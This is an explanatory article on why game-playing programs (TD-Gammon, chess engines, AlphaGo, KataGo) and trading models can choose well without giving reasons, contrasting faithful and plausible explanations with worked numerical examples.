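# Explaining the decisions of game-playing and trading AI: why a system can choose well without giving a reason

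## What counts as a reason for a move or a trade

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to people. Game-playing programs and securities-trading models are among its hardest cases. The best programs for backgammon, chess, Go and poker outplay human champions, and many banks and funds let models make buying and selling decisions. But anyone who looks for the reason behind a particular choice usually finds only a number.

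A single decision in backgammon shows the problem. Two players race their checkers around a board by throwing dice. A checker alone on a point can be hit, which sends it back to the start. Two or more together are safe, and they also stop the opponent from landing there. Suppose a program has thrown its dice and is comparing three legal moves. The first extends a wall in front of the opponent's rearmost checkers. The second runs one of the program's own rear checkers to safety. The third hits an enemy checker but leaves one of the program's own alone within easy range. The program estimates its chance of winning at 0.53 after the blocking move, 0.51 after the running move and 0.44 after the hitting move, and it plays the block.

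A backgammon program's estimates rank the moves, and if they are sound, the program has chosen well. A human player who reads them knows which move to make in this position with this roll, but they don't help the player choose a move two turns later, when the checkers are in different places.

An evaluation function gives a position a number. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. One of the simplest policies is to play the move with the highest number. Search means examining possible continuations before choosing, such as the opponent's possible rolls, the replies to each, and the replies to those. The program in the example hardly searches. It compares the positions that its possible moves would leave. TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that learned by playing against itself, worked in roughly this way at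 first. A trading model can have a similar structure. It takes in recent prices and orders instead of a position, and might forecast that a share will rise 0.03 per cent in ten minutes. Its policy turns that forecast into an order, which the forecast explains about as well as the number 0.53 explains the block in the game example.

### Four questions inside "why?"

"Why did it play that?" can mean at least four things, and a good answer for one meaning may be useless or false for another.

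- What inside the system produced the choice? The literal answer is arithmetic: the evaluation function took in three positions, multiplied and added, and the block came out highest. A more useful answer would name the features of the position on which the number depended.
- What makes the choice good? This is a question about backgammon. If the wall traps two enemy checkers, it traps them whoever builds it, and a coach who has never heard of the program can point that out.
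- Why does it beat a named alternative? Against the hitting move, the answer may be safety. Against the running move it cannot be, since both moves are safe, and somebody has to say why the wall is worth more than the escape.
- What can a person learn from the answer? The player wants something that still holds in the next game, along the lines of "build the wall before you run", with some idea of when it fails.

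The cause of a choice can easily differ from what makes it good. Suppose the 0.53 had little to do with the wall, and the network had instead learned in training to favour positions with the checkers spread evenly, which the blocking move happens to produce. The move is still good, and the coach's explanation of why it is good is still correct, but it is wrong as an explanation of why the program chose it. Eventually a position will come up where an even spread and a strong wall call for different moves, and anyone who uses the coach's explanation to predict the program's move will get it wrong.

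The same mistake is easy to make with a trade. Someone might say that a model bought a share because earnings were strong. Strong earnings may be a good reason to own the share, but they weren't the model's reason if it never received the earnings data.

### Faithful, plausible and contrastive

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, names this difference. It calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. "It played the block because the wall traps two checkers" will convince any club player, but whether it is faithful depends on what changed the program's score for the move. In the case just imagined, the faithful explanation is the even spread, which most players would consider a rather weak reason.

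*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how persuasively it supports the model's output, regardless of whether the output is correct or the explanation is faithful. A fluent enough commentator could therefore give a plausible explanation for the 0.44 move.

Engineers can easily build a system that gives plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they accurately describe how it makes decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes doing this by training a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaching it to the model. For backgammon, engineers would train the generator on annotated games until, given a position and a move, it wrote the sort of remark an annotator writes. Its comments might be excellent backgammon analysis, but nothing would connect them to the 0.53, because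 the generator never uses the evaluation function. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the training of large language models similarly favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are accurate about the model.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing the parts of the input that a model marks as important with the parts that people mark. Faithfulness is much harder to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can change with the task and the model. It calls this an open validation problem. Faithfulness is also hard to check for a backgammon network. An engineer can print every multiplication the network performs, but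 must still show that a short description in a player's vocabulary, such as "it favours an even spread", is true of all that arithmetic.

A contrastive explanation addresses why a system chose one option instead of another. Being contrastive doesn't make an explanation faithful or plausible, but it does keep it short, because the explanation can leave out whatever the two options share. The blocking move and the running move both leave the program's checkers safe, so an explanation of why the program blocked instead of running doesn't need to mention safety. The explanation also depends on the alternative, so a player who was tempted to run learns nothing useful from the reason for preferring the block to the hit.

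### People have the same gap

A standard for programs should not rest on the assumption that people meet it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* links plausibility to the human habit of putting together a story afterwards to justify what one has done. The classic evidence for this habit comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In a supposed consumer survey at a shop, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one.

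The interviewers then asked each person why, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or "were dealing with a madman".

The case is clear because the answers were wrong in two ways. Nobody named position, which had influenced the choices, and any reason that cited better quality was also wrong about the goods, since the pairs did not differ. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by consulting a general theory of what would be a sensible cause, rather than by looking inward to find the actual one. On this view, people are right about why they chose something only when the true cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing one would expect. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) later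 made a similar point about feelings. When asked why they like something, people give whatever reasons are easy to recall and seem convincing, and these may be partly wrong. In the terms above, people's explanations are plausible but only sometimes faithful, more or less by luck.

Nisbett and Wilson listed several limits of the experiment. They had found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers through the smell of garments. They could only guess at how it works, and suggested that perhaps shoppers hold off on the items they see first. Some of the people who denied the effect may have wanted to avoid looking silly. The studies also did not rule out that people could sometimes report accurately, for instance with coaching or if someone interrupted them while they were deciding.

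*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the stocking researchers' review of earlier research selective and argued that their data might reflect what subjects thought the experimenter wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the conclusions later writers have drawn from the stocking study. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, and that a stocking's position is a cause of that process, so a person can miss the cause and still report the process reliably. This argument may well vindicate introspection, but it does less to support the reasons people give, because someone who asks "why that pair?" generally wants to know about the cause too.

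Chess grandmasters, too, were "elusive in articulating why" they made their intuitively good moves, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. A grandmaster can at least take further questions and try out a reason on a colleague, whereas the backgammon program provides only its three numbers.

### Michie's demand

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, thought designers should build machines to do more than make good decisions. He liked to tell the story of a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought to Toronto in 1977. It played a single ending, king and queen against king and rook. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, wrote that Thompson had made the machine work backwards through all of the roughly four million possible positions and store what to do in each in a look-up table. The side with the queen can win from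 nearly every position, and chess masters can ordinarily force the win against any human defender. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, quote Michie's account of two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, who played the queen's side against the table and failed to win despite repeated attempts.

The masters wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but the table only listed a move for each position. It contained no general rules such as "at this stage the king must go to the edge". Telling the masters that a move was the entry for that position would have been a perfectly faithful explanation, but useless to them.

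Michie considered whether a person could understand a program and whether they could carry it out. A person can carry out the look-up table, which could be printed like a telephone directory, but cannot understand its entries. At the other extreme is a tiny program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line to the end. A person can understand this program and check that it is correct, but cannot follow it in their head beyond a few moves and countermoves. Other programs fall between these extremes because they use rules for whole classes of positions, or break the ending into stages with a goal for each. A person can both understand and carry out some of these programs. Michie called this range the human window, and he wanted designers to find out whether it exists for a given task and, if it does, to build inside it. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*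 (Michie, 1982) therefore lists intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside accuracy and speed.

In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), Michie described a practical test for machine-made rules: show them to a specialist in the subject and ask whether she understands them and can check them in her head. His example of a failure came from Ross Quinlan, whose program used classified examples to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions. Quinlan gave it 715 positions from the ending of king and rook against king and knight, and asked for a rule that recognises when the knight's side is lost within three single moves. Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position. The program produced a tree of 177 nodes in 34 seconds, and the tree was as accurate as the best search program Quinlan could write and ran five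 times faster. But a chess master could not understand it at all; Michie wrote of "a total blackout". So a system can consist entirely of explicit rules and still offer a person no reason. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, recounts that by 1988 Michie's strictest criterion also required a machine to teach its rule to people and improve their performance.

### What people want a reason for

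How much any of this matters depends on what the person asking intends to do with the answer.

Some people want an explanation they can learn from. Michie describes a program that produced rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 307 cases. The rules misdiagnosed only one of 376 new cases. For comparison, the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had put his own knowledge into rules, which reached 83 per cent accuracy, and 93 after hard work. He then adopted the machine's rules as his reference material. A learner like Jacobsen mainly needs to know what makes a diagnosis right, in a form he can use, and how the machine arrived at the rules would matter little to him. A grandmaster who consults a chess program mid-game has a narrower need, which is a reason to prefer the program's move to his own. As van Emden and Vellino point out, if he already has a decent move in mind, just seeing a stronger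 one will probably not change his mind.

An explanation used to find a system's faults must reflect how the system actually makes its decisions. Van Emden and Vellino retell a magazine report about the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, which in the 1970s put a rolling mill under computer control and kept the human operators as supervisors who could override it. The operators could not understand what the mill was doing. At first they felt the urge to step in when the computer was performing better than they could. Once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when it was needed. An explanation that was merely plausible would not have helped them, and might have made things worse, because they were there to catch the controller's errors.

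Faithfulness matters even more when an explanation is used to hold someone responsible. Because legal consequences can depend on whether an explanation is faithful, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Suppose a trading model sells heavily, the price drops, and the firm explains that the model was reacting to bad news about the company. There was bad news, and selling on it was defensible, so everyone is satisfied. But if the model was in fact reacting to a broken price feed, nobody questions the people who should have been watching the feed, and it stays broken.

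## How game programs choose a move and where the reason is lost

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, the self-taught backgammon program, at IBM. It played so well that the world's best players changed their openings because of it. The program is also small enough that one can follow a decision from the board to the move.

### From the board to a number

The first networks received only a raw description of the board, with no input for a wall or a checker in danger. Backgammon has 24 points, and each point had four inputs for each colour, making 192 in all. Three of the four stood for one, two and three checkers, and the fourth for any beyond three. Six more inputs recorded the checkers that had been hit, the checkers already off the board and whose turn it was, bringing the total to 198.

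The inputs fed into a layer of up to 40 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplied every input by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Four output units then did the same with the hidden units' numbers. With 40 hidden units, the network had about 8,000 weights.

The four outputs estimate each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, which counts double. If White's chances are 0.40 for an ordinary win and 0.13 for a gammon, and Black's are 0.37 and 0.10, White can expect 0.40 + 0.26 − 0.37 − 0.20 = 0.09 points from the game, which players call the equity. The program plays the move that leads to the best equity.

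*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the best network with raw inputs had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' recorded games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports that the best of these networks had 80 hidden units and more than 25,000 weights, and trained on over 300,000 games. A network of that size must have had roughly 300 inputs. Some later summaries give it 198, but that is the number for the raw version, and 198 inputs with 80 hidden units would need only about 16,000 weights.

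Networks with the added features became TD-Gammon. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players, and version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie.

### A network small enough to print

A toy network shows how the reason is lost. Suppose the blocking move and the running move from the earlier example each move a single checker. The block takes a spare checker from point S to point P, where it extends the wall. The run takes a rear checker from point B to safety on point R. Every other checker stays put, so the network needs only four inputs, one for each point, set to 1 if a checker is there and 0 if not. The inputs for P and B are 1 after the block, and those for R and S are 1 after the run.

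The network has three hidden units, with these weights:

| Hidden unit | From P | From R | From B | From S | Value after block | Value after run | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.690 | 0.3 |

After the block, the first unit adds 0.8 and 0.3 to get 1.1, which the squashing function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns into 0.750. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the three hidden values and applies the same function. The block scores 0.53 and the run scores 0.51, so the program blocks.

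Before the final squashing, the first hidden unit adds 0.068 to the block's lead, the second adds 0.086, and the third subtracts 0.072. These three figures depend on all twelve first-layer weights. The largest weight in the network is the 0.8 from P, the wall point, but the wall doesn't explain the choice, because the block still wins by 0.521 to 0.513 when that weight is set to zero. The only first-layer weight that reverses the choice when set to zero is the 0.7 from R to the second hidden unit, and a player can't use that fact even though it is true of how the program reached its decision.

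In the real network the same kind of difference is spread over thousands of weights. The ranking of moves is also more reliable than the equity estimates behind it. Tesauro found that these estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although master play often depends on much smaller differences. The program still ranked moves well because the candidates in any one position look alike, so its estimates for them are off by about the same amount and the errors cancel. The errors do not cancel when a player must decide whether to accept a doubled stake, since that decision depends on the estimate itself. *The neural net backgammon programs*, a web page last updated in 2001, reports that Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, found that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon.

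### What the training keeps

Nobody chose those weights. The network started with random ones and played both sides of every game, and after each move it corrected itself with a rule called temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton had devised:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here w is the list of all the weights, so the left-hand side is the change to them after move t. Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at move t, and Y(t+1) is its estimate one move later, so the square bracket is the change in the estimate. The learning rate α is a small constant that keeps each correction modest. The gradient ∇Y(k) lists, for every weight, how much the estimate for position k would rise if that weight rose slightly. The sum runs over all the positions in the game so far, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction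 affects the estimates for earlier positions. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate. With four outputs, the program calculates a correction for each and adds them.

Suppose the estimate of White's chances falls from 0.53 to 0.47 in one move. The bracket is −0.06, and the rule shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered the estimate. In his experiments with raw inputs, Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7. With that λ, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it 0.7 of it, the one before that 0.49, and a position ten moves back less than 0.03.

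White's chances may have fallen because Black hit a lone checker. That would be a good reason to rate the earlier position lower, but the update rule uses only the −0.06 change and the gradients, so the reason isn't stored. A game between decent players lasts 50 to 60 moves, so 200,000 games produce more than ten million corrections, all added to the same 8,000 weights.

A player can still recognise some of what the network learned. When Tesauro plotted the weights of two of the 40 hidden units, he saw that one responded to the lead in the race and the other to the makings of an attack, such as strong points in Black's home area and White checkers waiting to re-enter. This is good evidence that training had produced useful concepts, but much weaker evidence about why the program chose any given move, because the choice depends on all 40 units together and a person could interpret only some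 of them.

### Players supply the reasons

TD-Gammon's most famous departure from expert play was on the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to put a lone checker on their own 5-point, which is called slotting. If the opponent doesn't hit that checker, the player can cover it with another next turn and hold a valuable block. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to split its two rear checkers, moving one of them forward from the 24-point to the 23-point.

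TD-Gammon rated the split only slightly above the slot for opening rolls of 2-1 and 5-1. In 1994 Woolsey played and annotated a match with Jeremy Bagai, and Tesauro supplied TD-Gammon's equities for the leading moves. *Woolsey-Bagai Match* lists +0.006 for the split and −0.012 for the slot with a 2-1, and +0.021 and −0.006 with a 5-1.

Rollouts persuaded people. In a rollout, a computer plays the position after each candidate move to the end thousands of times with different dice, and picks the move with the best average result. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured the split. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments, and Tesauro writes that by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

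A rollout is evidence that a move is good, but it doesn't explain why, since it only replaces one number with an average of thousands. The result can also be skewed by weaknesses in the program that plays the games. A slotted checker that gets hit often leads to a back game, in which a player holds points deep in the opponent's home and waits for a late shot. Backgammon Galore's *Opening Rolls* warned that a program that is weak in back games might therefore undervalue slotting. This warning proved partly right. According to Robertie (2006), *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, the slot rose in value for 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 as later programs learned to play back games better, and it became the preferred play again for 2-1. The split remained clearly better for 4-1 and slightly better for 5-1.

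By then players had worked out an explanation. The other half of the roll brings a checker down to help build the next point, and the right choice depends on where that checker lands. After a 4-1 it lands on the 9-point, where 30 of the 36 rolls will make a good new blocking point next turn, so the player doesn't need to gamble. After a 2-1 it lands on the 11-point and helps much less, so the risk of slotting is worth taking. Robertie drew from this the general rule that players should take fewer risks when more of their next rolls will improve their position anyway.

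This explanation is useful to a learner because it carries over to other positions. But it cannot be why TD-Gammon split, because TD-Gammon split with all three rolls, including the 2-1, where Robertie's rule recommends the slot. The explanation fits the choices of later, stronger programs, and people found it by comparing those choices.

Another case shows how little such an explanation can add. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gives four moves of four points each. He used two of them to hit and make a point, and the other two to build a block on his 7-point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose the same first two moves but used the other two to bring two rear checkers up from the 21-point to the 17-point. Most experts thought the 21-point was better to hold. In a long rollout, TD-Gammon's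 play came out nearly a tenth of a point ahead, and experts began to conclude that the 17-point must be a much better holding point than they had realised. That may well be true, but it mostly restates the rollout result in backgammon terms.

Sometimes the invented reason appeared under the program's own name. The published notes to Woolsey and Bagai's match include chatty remarks labelled "TD". In one game Bagai had to bring a hit checker back into play with a 2-1. TD-Gammon's top choice, which neither expert had listed, was to enter and then slot the 5-point with a checker that two enemy checkers could hit. Its equity was −0.248, against −0.265 for Bagai's move. According to the remark beside it, Bagai already had more checkers back, so another hit would do him little harm, and Woolsey had no strong points at home to make it dangerous. The advice is sensible, but a network with four numerical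 outputs cannot have written it, so a person must have seen the equity and worked out what might justify it.

Players who copied the programs' moves without knowing the reasons for them sometimes played badly. NextGammon's *Lesson 5* notes that imitating the programs' opening moves was fine, but that players soon began making serious mistakes in other parts of the game.

### Does search bring the reason back?

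Chess programs look much further ahead than TD-Gammon did. A chess position offers 30 to 40 moves, whereas a backgammon program must allow for 21 different rolls with about 20 legal plays each. Search also produces a line of play, which looks a lot like a reason.

The classic method is minimax. The program assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and it picks the move whose worst case is best. In this example it considers three moves with two replies each, and values the resulting positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

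| Move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn with the knight | +100 | −200 | −200 |
| Put a rook on the open file | +35 | +20 | +20 |
| Advance the edge pawn | +12 | +30 | +12 |

A program that did not search the replies might take the pawn. Minimax finds that the second reply captures the knight, so the program plays the rook move, which has a value of +20. The sequence of best moves for both sides, here the rook move followed by reply 2, is the principal variation. A real search does the same over many more moves, passing the values back up one level at a time.

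Many players treat the principal variation as the explanation, and a line of play does explain why the program rejected the capture. "If you take the pawn, you lose the knight" is contrastive, and any club player can check it on the board. It is also faithful, because the loss of the knight gave the capture its value of −200.

The program preferred the rook move to the edge pawn because the rook move's line ends in a position worth +20 centipawns and the pawn move's line ends in one worth +12. Neither side has won anything in either line. The difference of eight centipawns comes from the evaluation function, applied at the end of each line, so a player who asks why the first final position is better has the same question the backgammon player started with. A longer search only postpones this question. If the program's advantage is a slightly safer king or a pawn that will be weak for the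 next forty moves, that advantage may be unchanged at the end of a twenty-move line.

The principal variation explains a move best when the move forces mate, but even then it shows only one defence, and a forced mate must work against all of them. A player who asks "what if the king goes the other way?" needs a second line. The program can provide one, and for a mate in three the player can soon confirm that no defence has been missed. The same is true of a combination that wins a piece by force.

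Woolsey thought the chess computers of his day were tremendous in positions where a player could calculate, but weak in vague ones. He found TD-Gammon strongest in vague positions, and called its judgement about when to play boldly and when to play safe "nothing short of phenomenal". So a line of moves was least likely to explain TD-Gammon's judgement where that judgement was strongest.

### Perfect play without a reason

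Programs without neural networks can also choose well without giving a reason, as Thompson's look-up table for king and queen against king and rook showed. Such tables, now called endgame tablebases, store perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. The program that builds one first marks every position in which a side is checkmated. It then marks every position from which a player can give checkmate as a win in one move. If every move a player has leads to a win for the opponent, the program marks the position as a loss. It continues working backward in this way until it can mark no more positions. No step uses an estimate or a learned weight.

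Every verdict in the table has a complete proof, which consists of all the lines that lead from the position to mate. For a mate in three, that proof is reason enough. But the longest forced win with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through a six-piece win of more than 240 moves and found that a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. A person can confirm that each move keeps the win without knowing what the winning side is trying to do.

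### Move 37

Go offers far more moves than chess, and for decades nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search. The program grows a tree of possible continuations by running thousands of short explorations, each in the same four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried, with a bonus for moves that a policy network considers likely.
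2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It estimates who is winning there. AlphaGo averaged the verdict of a second network with the result of a fast game played out to the end.
4. It passes the estimate back along the path and updates the average score of every move on it.

After searching, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often. Following the most explored move at each step still gives a principal variation, but this line explains the choice less faithfully than it would in minimax. A minimax score comes from the position at the end of the principal variation, whereas a score in Monte Carlo tree search is an average over thousands of lines, of which the principal variation is only one.

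On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long thought that a shoulder hit this high gives the opponent too much territory underneath. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became a well-known example of machine originality.

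David Silver, who led the project, later looked up what the program had computed and told *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. This figure came from a network trained to predict human moves, so it measures how surprising the move was to players, though people often repeat it as if it explained the choice. AlphaGo chose the move because its search found good average results for it despite the low probability. Professionals later explained how the stone worked with others across the board. Their analysis may be right about the game, but they had to do it themselves, much as the backgammon players did.

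### Strong chess with no line to show

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, removed the search. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates from the position alone. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, played whichever move had the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

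The network received only the current position, so it could not keep track of repeated positions. When almost every move was winning, it sometimes failed to make progress toward finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in those cases. The network's rating was much lower against other programs, at about 2300.

Stockfish looked ahead to label each example, but the training data kept only the label and left out the lines it had searched. If a move scored badly because it lost a knight three moves later, the transformer learned the low score without receiving the line that justified it. It can therefore correctly reject the move without being able to show a refutation. Some look-ahead may still happen inside such a network, as researchers have found in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, but the output doesn't show it.

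*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a model that matched the playing strength of the earlier 2024 result with about a thirtieth of the computation. The strongest chess engines still search, and they use a neural network to evaluate positions. They can show a line of play for every move, but the value at the end of that line comes from the network.

### When the judgement is wrong and the program keeps winning

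Trusting a program that gives no reason for its moves can be dangerous, even if it beats everyone. Wang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent solely to find mistakes in KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far above human level. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

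The attack's main trick exploits how KataGo evaluates groups of stones. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and keeps estimating that it is winning until the stones can't be saved. A competent amateur would see the danger. The method is simple enough for people to learn, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

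KataGo's win rate accurately reflected millions of games, but it had played most of them against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot does not build rings to exploit it. Tesauro had warned in 1995 that, in games without dice, a program that learns from self-play may explore only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that holds up when the program plays itself.

Repairing this weakness has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added positions with such rings to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 per cent of its games. When the researchers trained the program through repeated rounds against new attackers, the next attacker won 81 per cent. When they replaced the network with a transformer-based design, the program lost 78 per cent. Most of the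 successful new attacks were still variations on the ring.

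## How trading models choose a trade and why its reason is harder to find

The researchers who attacked KataGo could repeat their attack until they understood the fault, but nobody can repeat a trade that way. The reason for a trade is also harder to trace because a decision to buy usually passes through several programs, and each one gives the next little more than a number.

### From market data to a forecast

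A fund's trading system might buy a share for $50 at ten in the morning and sell it ten minutes later. The system first takes in data, such as recent trades, the orders waiting at the exchange, the prices of related shares, company accounts and news. From these it calculates trading signals, quantities that help to predict a price change. One signal might compare the number of shares people are offering to buy with the number they are offering to sell. The system expresses each signal as a distance from its average, so a reading of 1.4 means 1.4 standard deviations above average.

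A forecasting model then combines the signals. In the simplest kind of model, the forecast is a weighted sum:

forecast = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅₀s₅₀

Each s is the reading of one signal, and each w is a weight that the model learned from past prices. The usual unit is the basis point, a hundredth of a per cent. If the order signal reads 1.4 and has a weight of 0.5 basis points, it adds 0.7 to the forecast. All fifty signals together might look like this:

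| Signals about | Number pointing up | Their total | Number pointing down | Their total | Net, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting orders | 8 | +2.6 | 4 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Related shares | 5 | +1.8 | 4 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Recent price changes | 6 | +1.9 | 4 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| Trading volume | 5 | +1.3 | 5 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Accounts and news | 4 | +0.8 | 5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All fifty | 28 | +8.4 | 22 | −5.4 | +3.0 |

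The model forecasts a rise of 3 basis points, or 0.03 per cent. If buying the share and selling it again costs 2 basis points, the forecast is high enough to buy. The order signal contributes the most, at 0.7 basis points. That alone would not have covered the cost, and without it the forecast would still have been 2.3 and the system would still have bought. The same is true of every other signal that raised the forecast, so no single signal was sufficient or necessary for the purchase.

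Grouping the signals helps only a little. The forecast drops to 1.7 without the twelve signals about waiting orders and to 1.8 without the nine about related shares, and in either case the system doesn't buy. So "buyers outnumbered sellers" and "similar shares had gone up" are equally good candidates for the reason. Someone who sorted the signals differently, perhaps by how much time they cover, would get other candidates.

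Funds use such weak signals because they add up. If a signal has a correlation of 0.01 with the next price change, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the signal gets the direction right in 1/2 + arcsin(0.01)/π, or 50.3 per cent, of cases. Fifty unrelated signals of this strength have a combined correlation of 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07, and get the direction right 52.3 per cent of the time. Almost all of the model's advantage comes from having many signals, so no single signal is a good reason for a trade.

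In a weighted sum, each signal's contribution can at least be calculated exactly. In a neural network or a collection of decision trees, one signal's effect can depend on the values of others, so any method that divides credit among the signals, such as Shapley values, needs a rule for splitting their joint effects.

A firm can store the data, the readings, the weights and the forecast. It has to store the data as they stood at ten o'clock, because suppliers correct prices and companies restate their accounts, and the corrected figures might produce a different forecast. With a complete record, an engineer can reproduce the forecast of 3.0 exactly. But the record doesn't show why an order reading of 1.4 should be worth 0.7 basis points. The weight behind that figure came from fitting the model to past prices. If somebody had an economic reason for trying the signal, it is recorded in a research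 note, if anywhere.

### From the forecast to an order

Another program decides how much to buy. A common approach is to choose the amount x, in dollars, that maximises

f·x − c·x − (γ/2)·σ²·x²

where f is the forecast, c is the trading cost, σ is the typical size of a ten-minute price move and γ is a number that the fund sets according to how much risk it will accept. The first two terms give the expected profit after costs. The last term is a penalty for risk, which quadruples when the position doubles. The best amount is x = (f − c)/(γσ²). With f at 0.0003, c at 0.0002, σ at 0.003 and γ at 0.00005, this comes to about $222,000, or 4,400 shares. If the fund limits how much it holds in any one industry and has only $150,000 of room left, the program buys 3,000 shares instead.

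The industry limit explains why the program bought 3,000 shares and not 4,400. This explanation is contrastive, a risk manager can check it, and it is faithful because the program would have bought more without the limit. So the sizing step can preserve a reason better than the forecast does, as long as the program logs which limits applied.

Real funds choose hundreds of positions together, though, and the risk penalty depends on how all their prices move relative to each other. The program may buy a share with a forecast of zero because it offsets the risk of another holding, and that reason can't be found in the share's own signals.

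Finally, an execution program splits the purchase into small orders, since one large order would push up the price, and picks a time and price for each. The exchange records these orders and the resulting trades, but not the forecast. If the price rises too far before the program has finished, the fund might end up with only 1,800 shares, a number that depends on what other traders did in those few minutes. No record can show how the price would have moved if the fund had not traded.

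### Trading without a forecast

Some trading systems use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, much as TD-Gammon learned from winning and losing. The reward might be profit after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk. The trained program, or policy, takes in the state of the market and the fund's current holdings and gives a probability for each action, such as 0.46 for buying 1,000 shares, 0.33 for doing nothing and 0.21 for selling 1,000.

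Such a policy makes no separate forecast. In the earlier system, an engineer could tell whether a purchase was based on an expected price rise or was meant to offset another risk. This network combines price, cost and risk, so the three probabilities might be the same in both cases. Some of these systems also estimate the total future reward of each action, which resembles TD-Gammon's equity, but that estimate combines price, cost and risk as well.

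TD-Gammon practised on the real game, because self-play follows the same rules as any other game of backgammon. A trading policy often practises on recorded prices, which don't change when it buys. It can therefore learn to place orders far larger than a real market would absorb at those prices. Engineers can build a simulated market that reacts to orders, but the policy then learns to trade against simulated traders who behave as the engineers assumed.

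### A trade happens only once

A rollout could test TD-Gammon's opening moves by playing thousands of games from the same position, but a fund can't test a trade this way because it can't repeat the trade at the same moment in the market.

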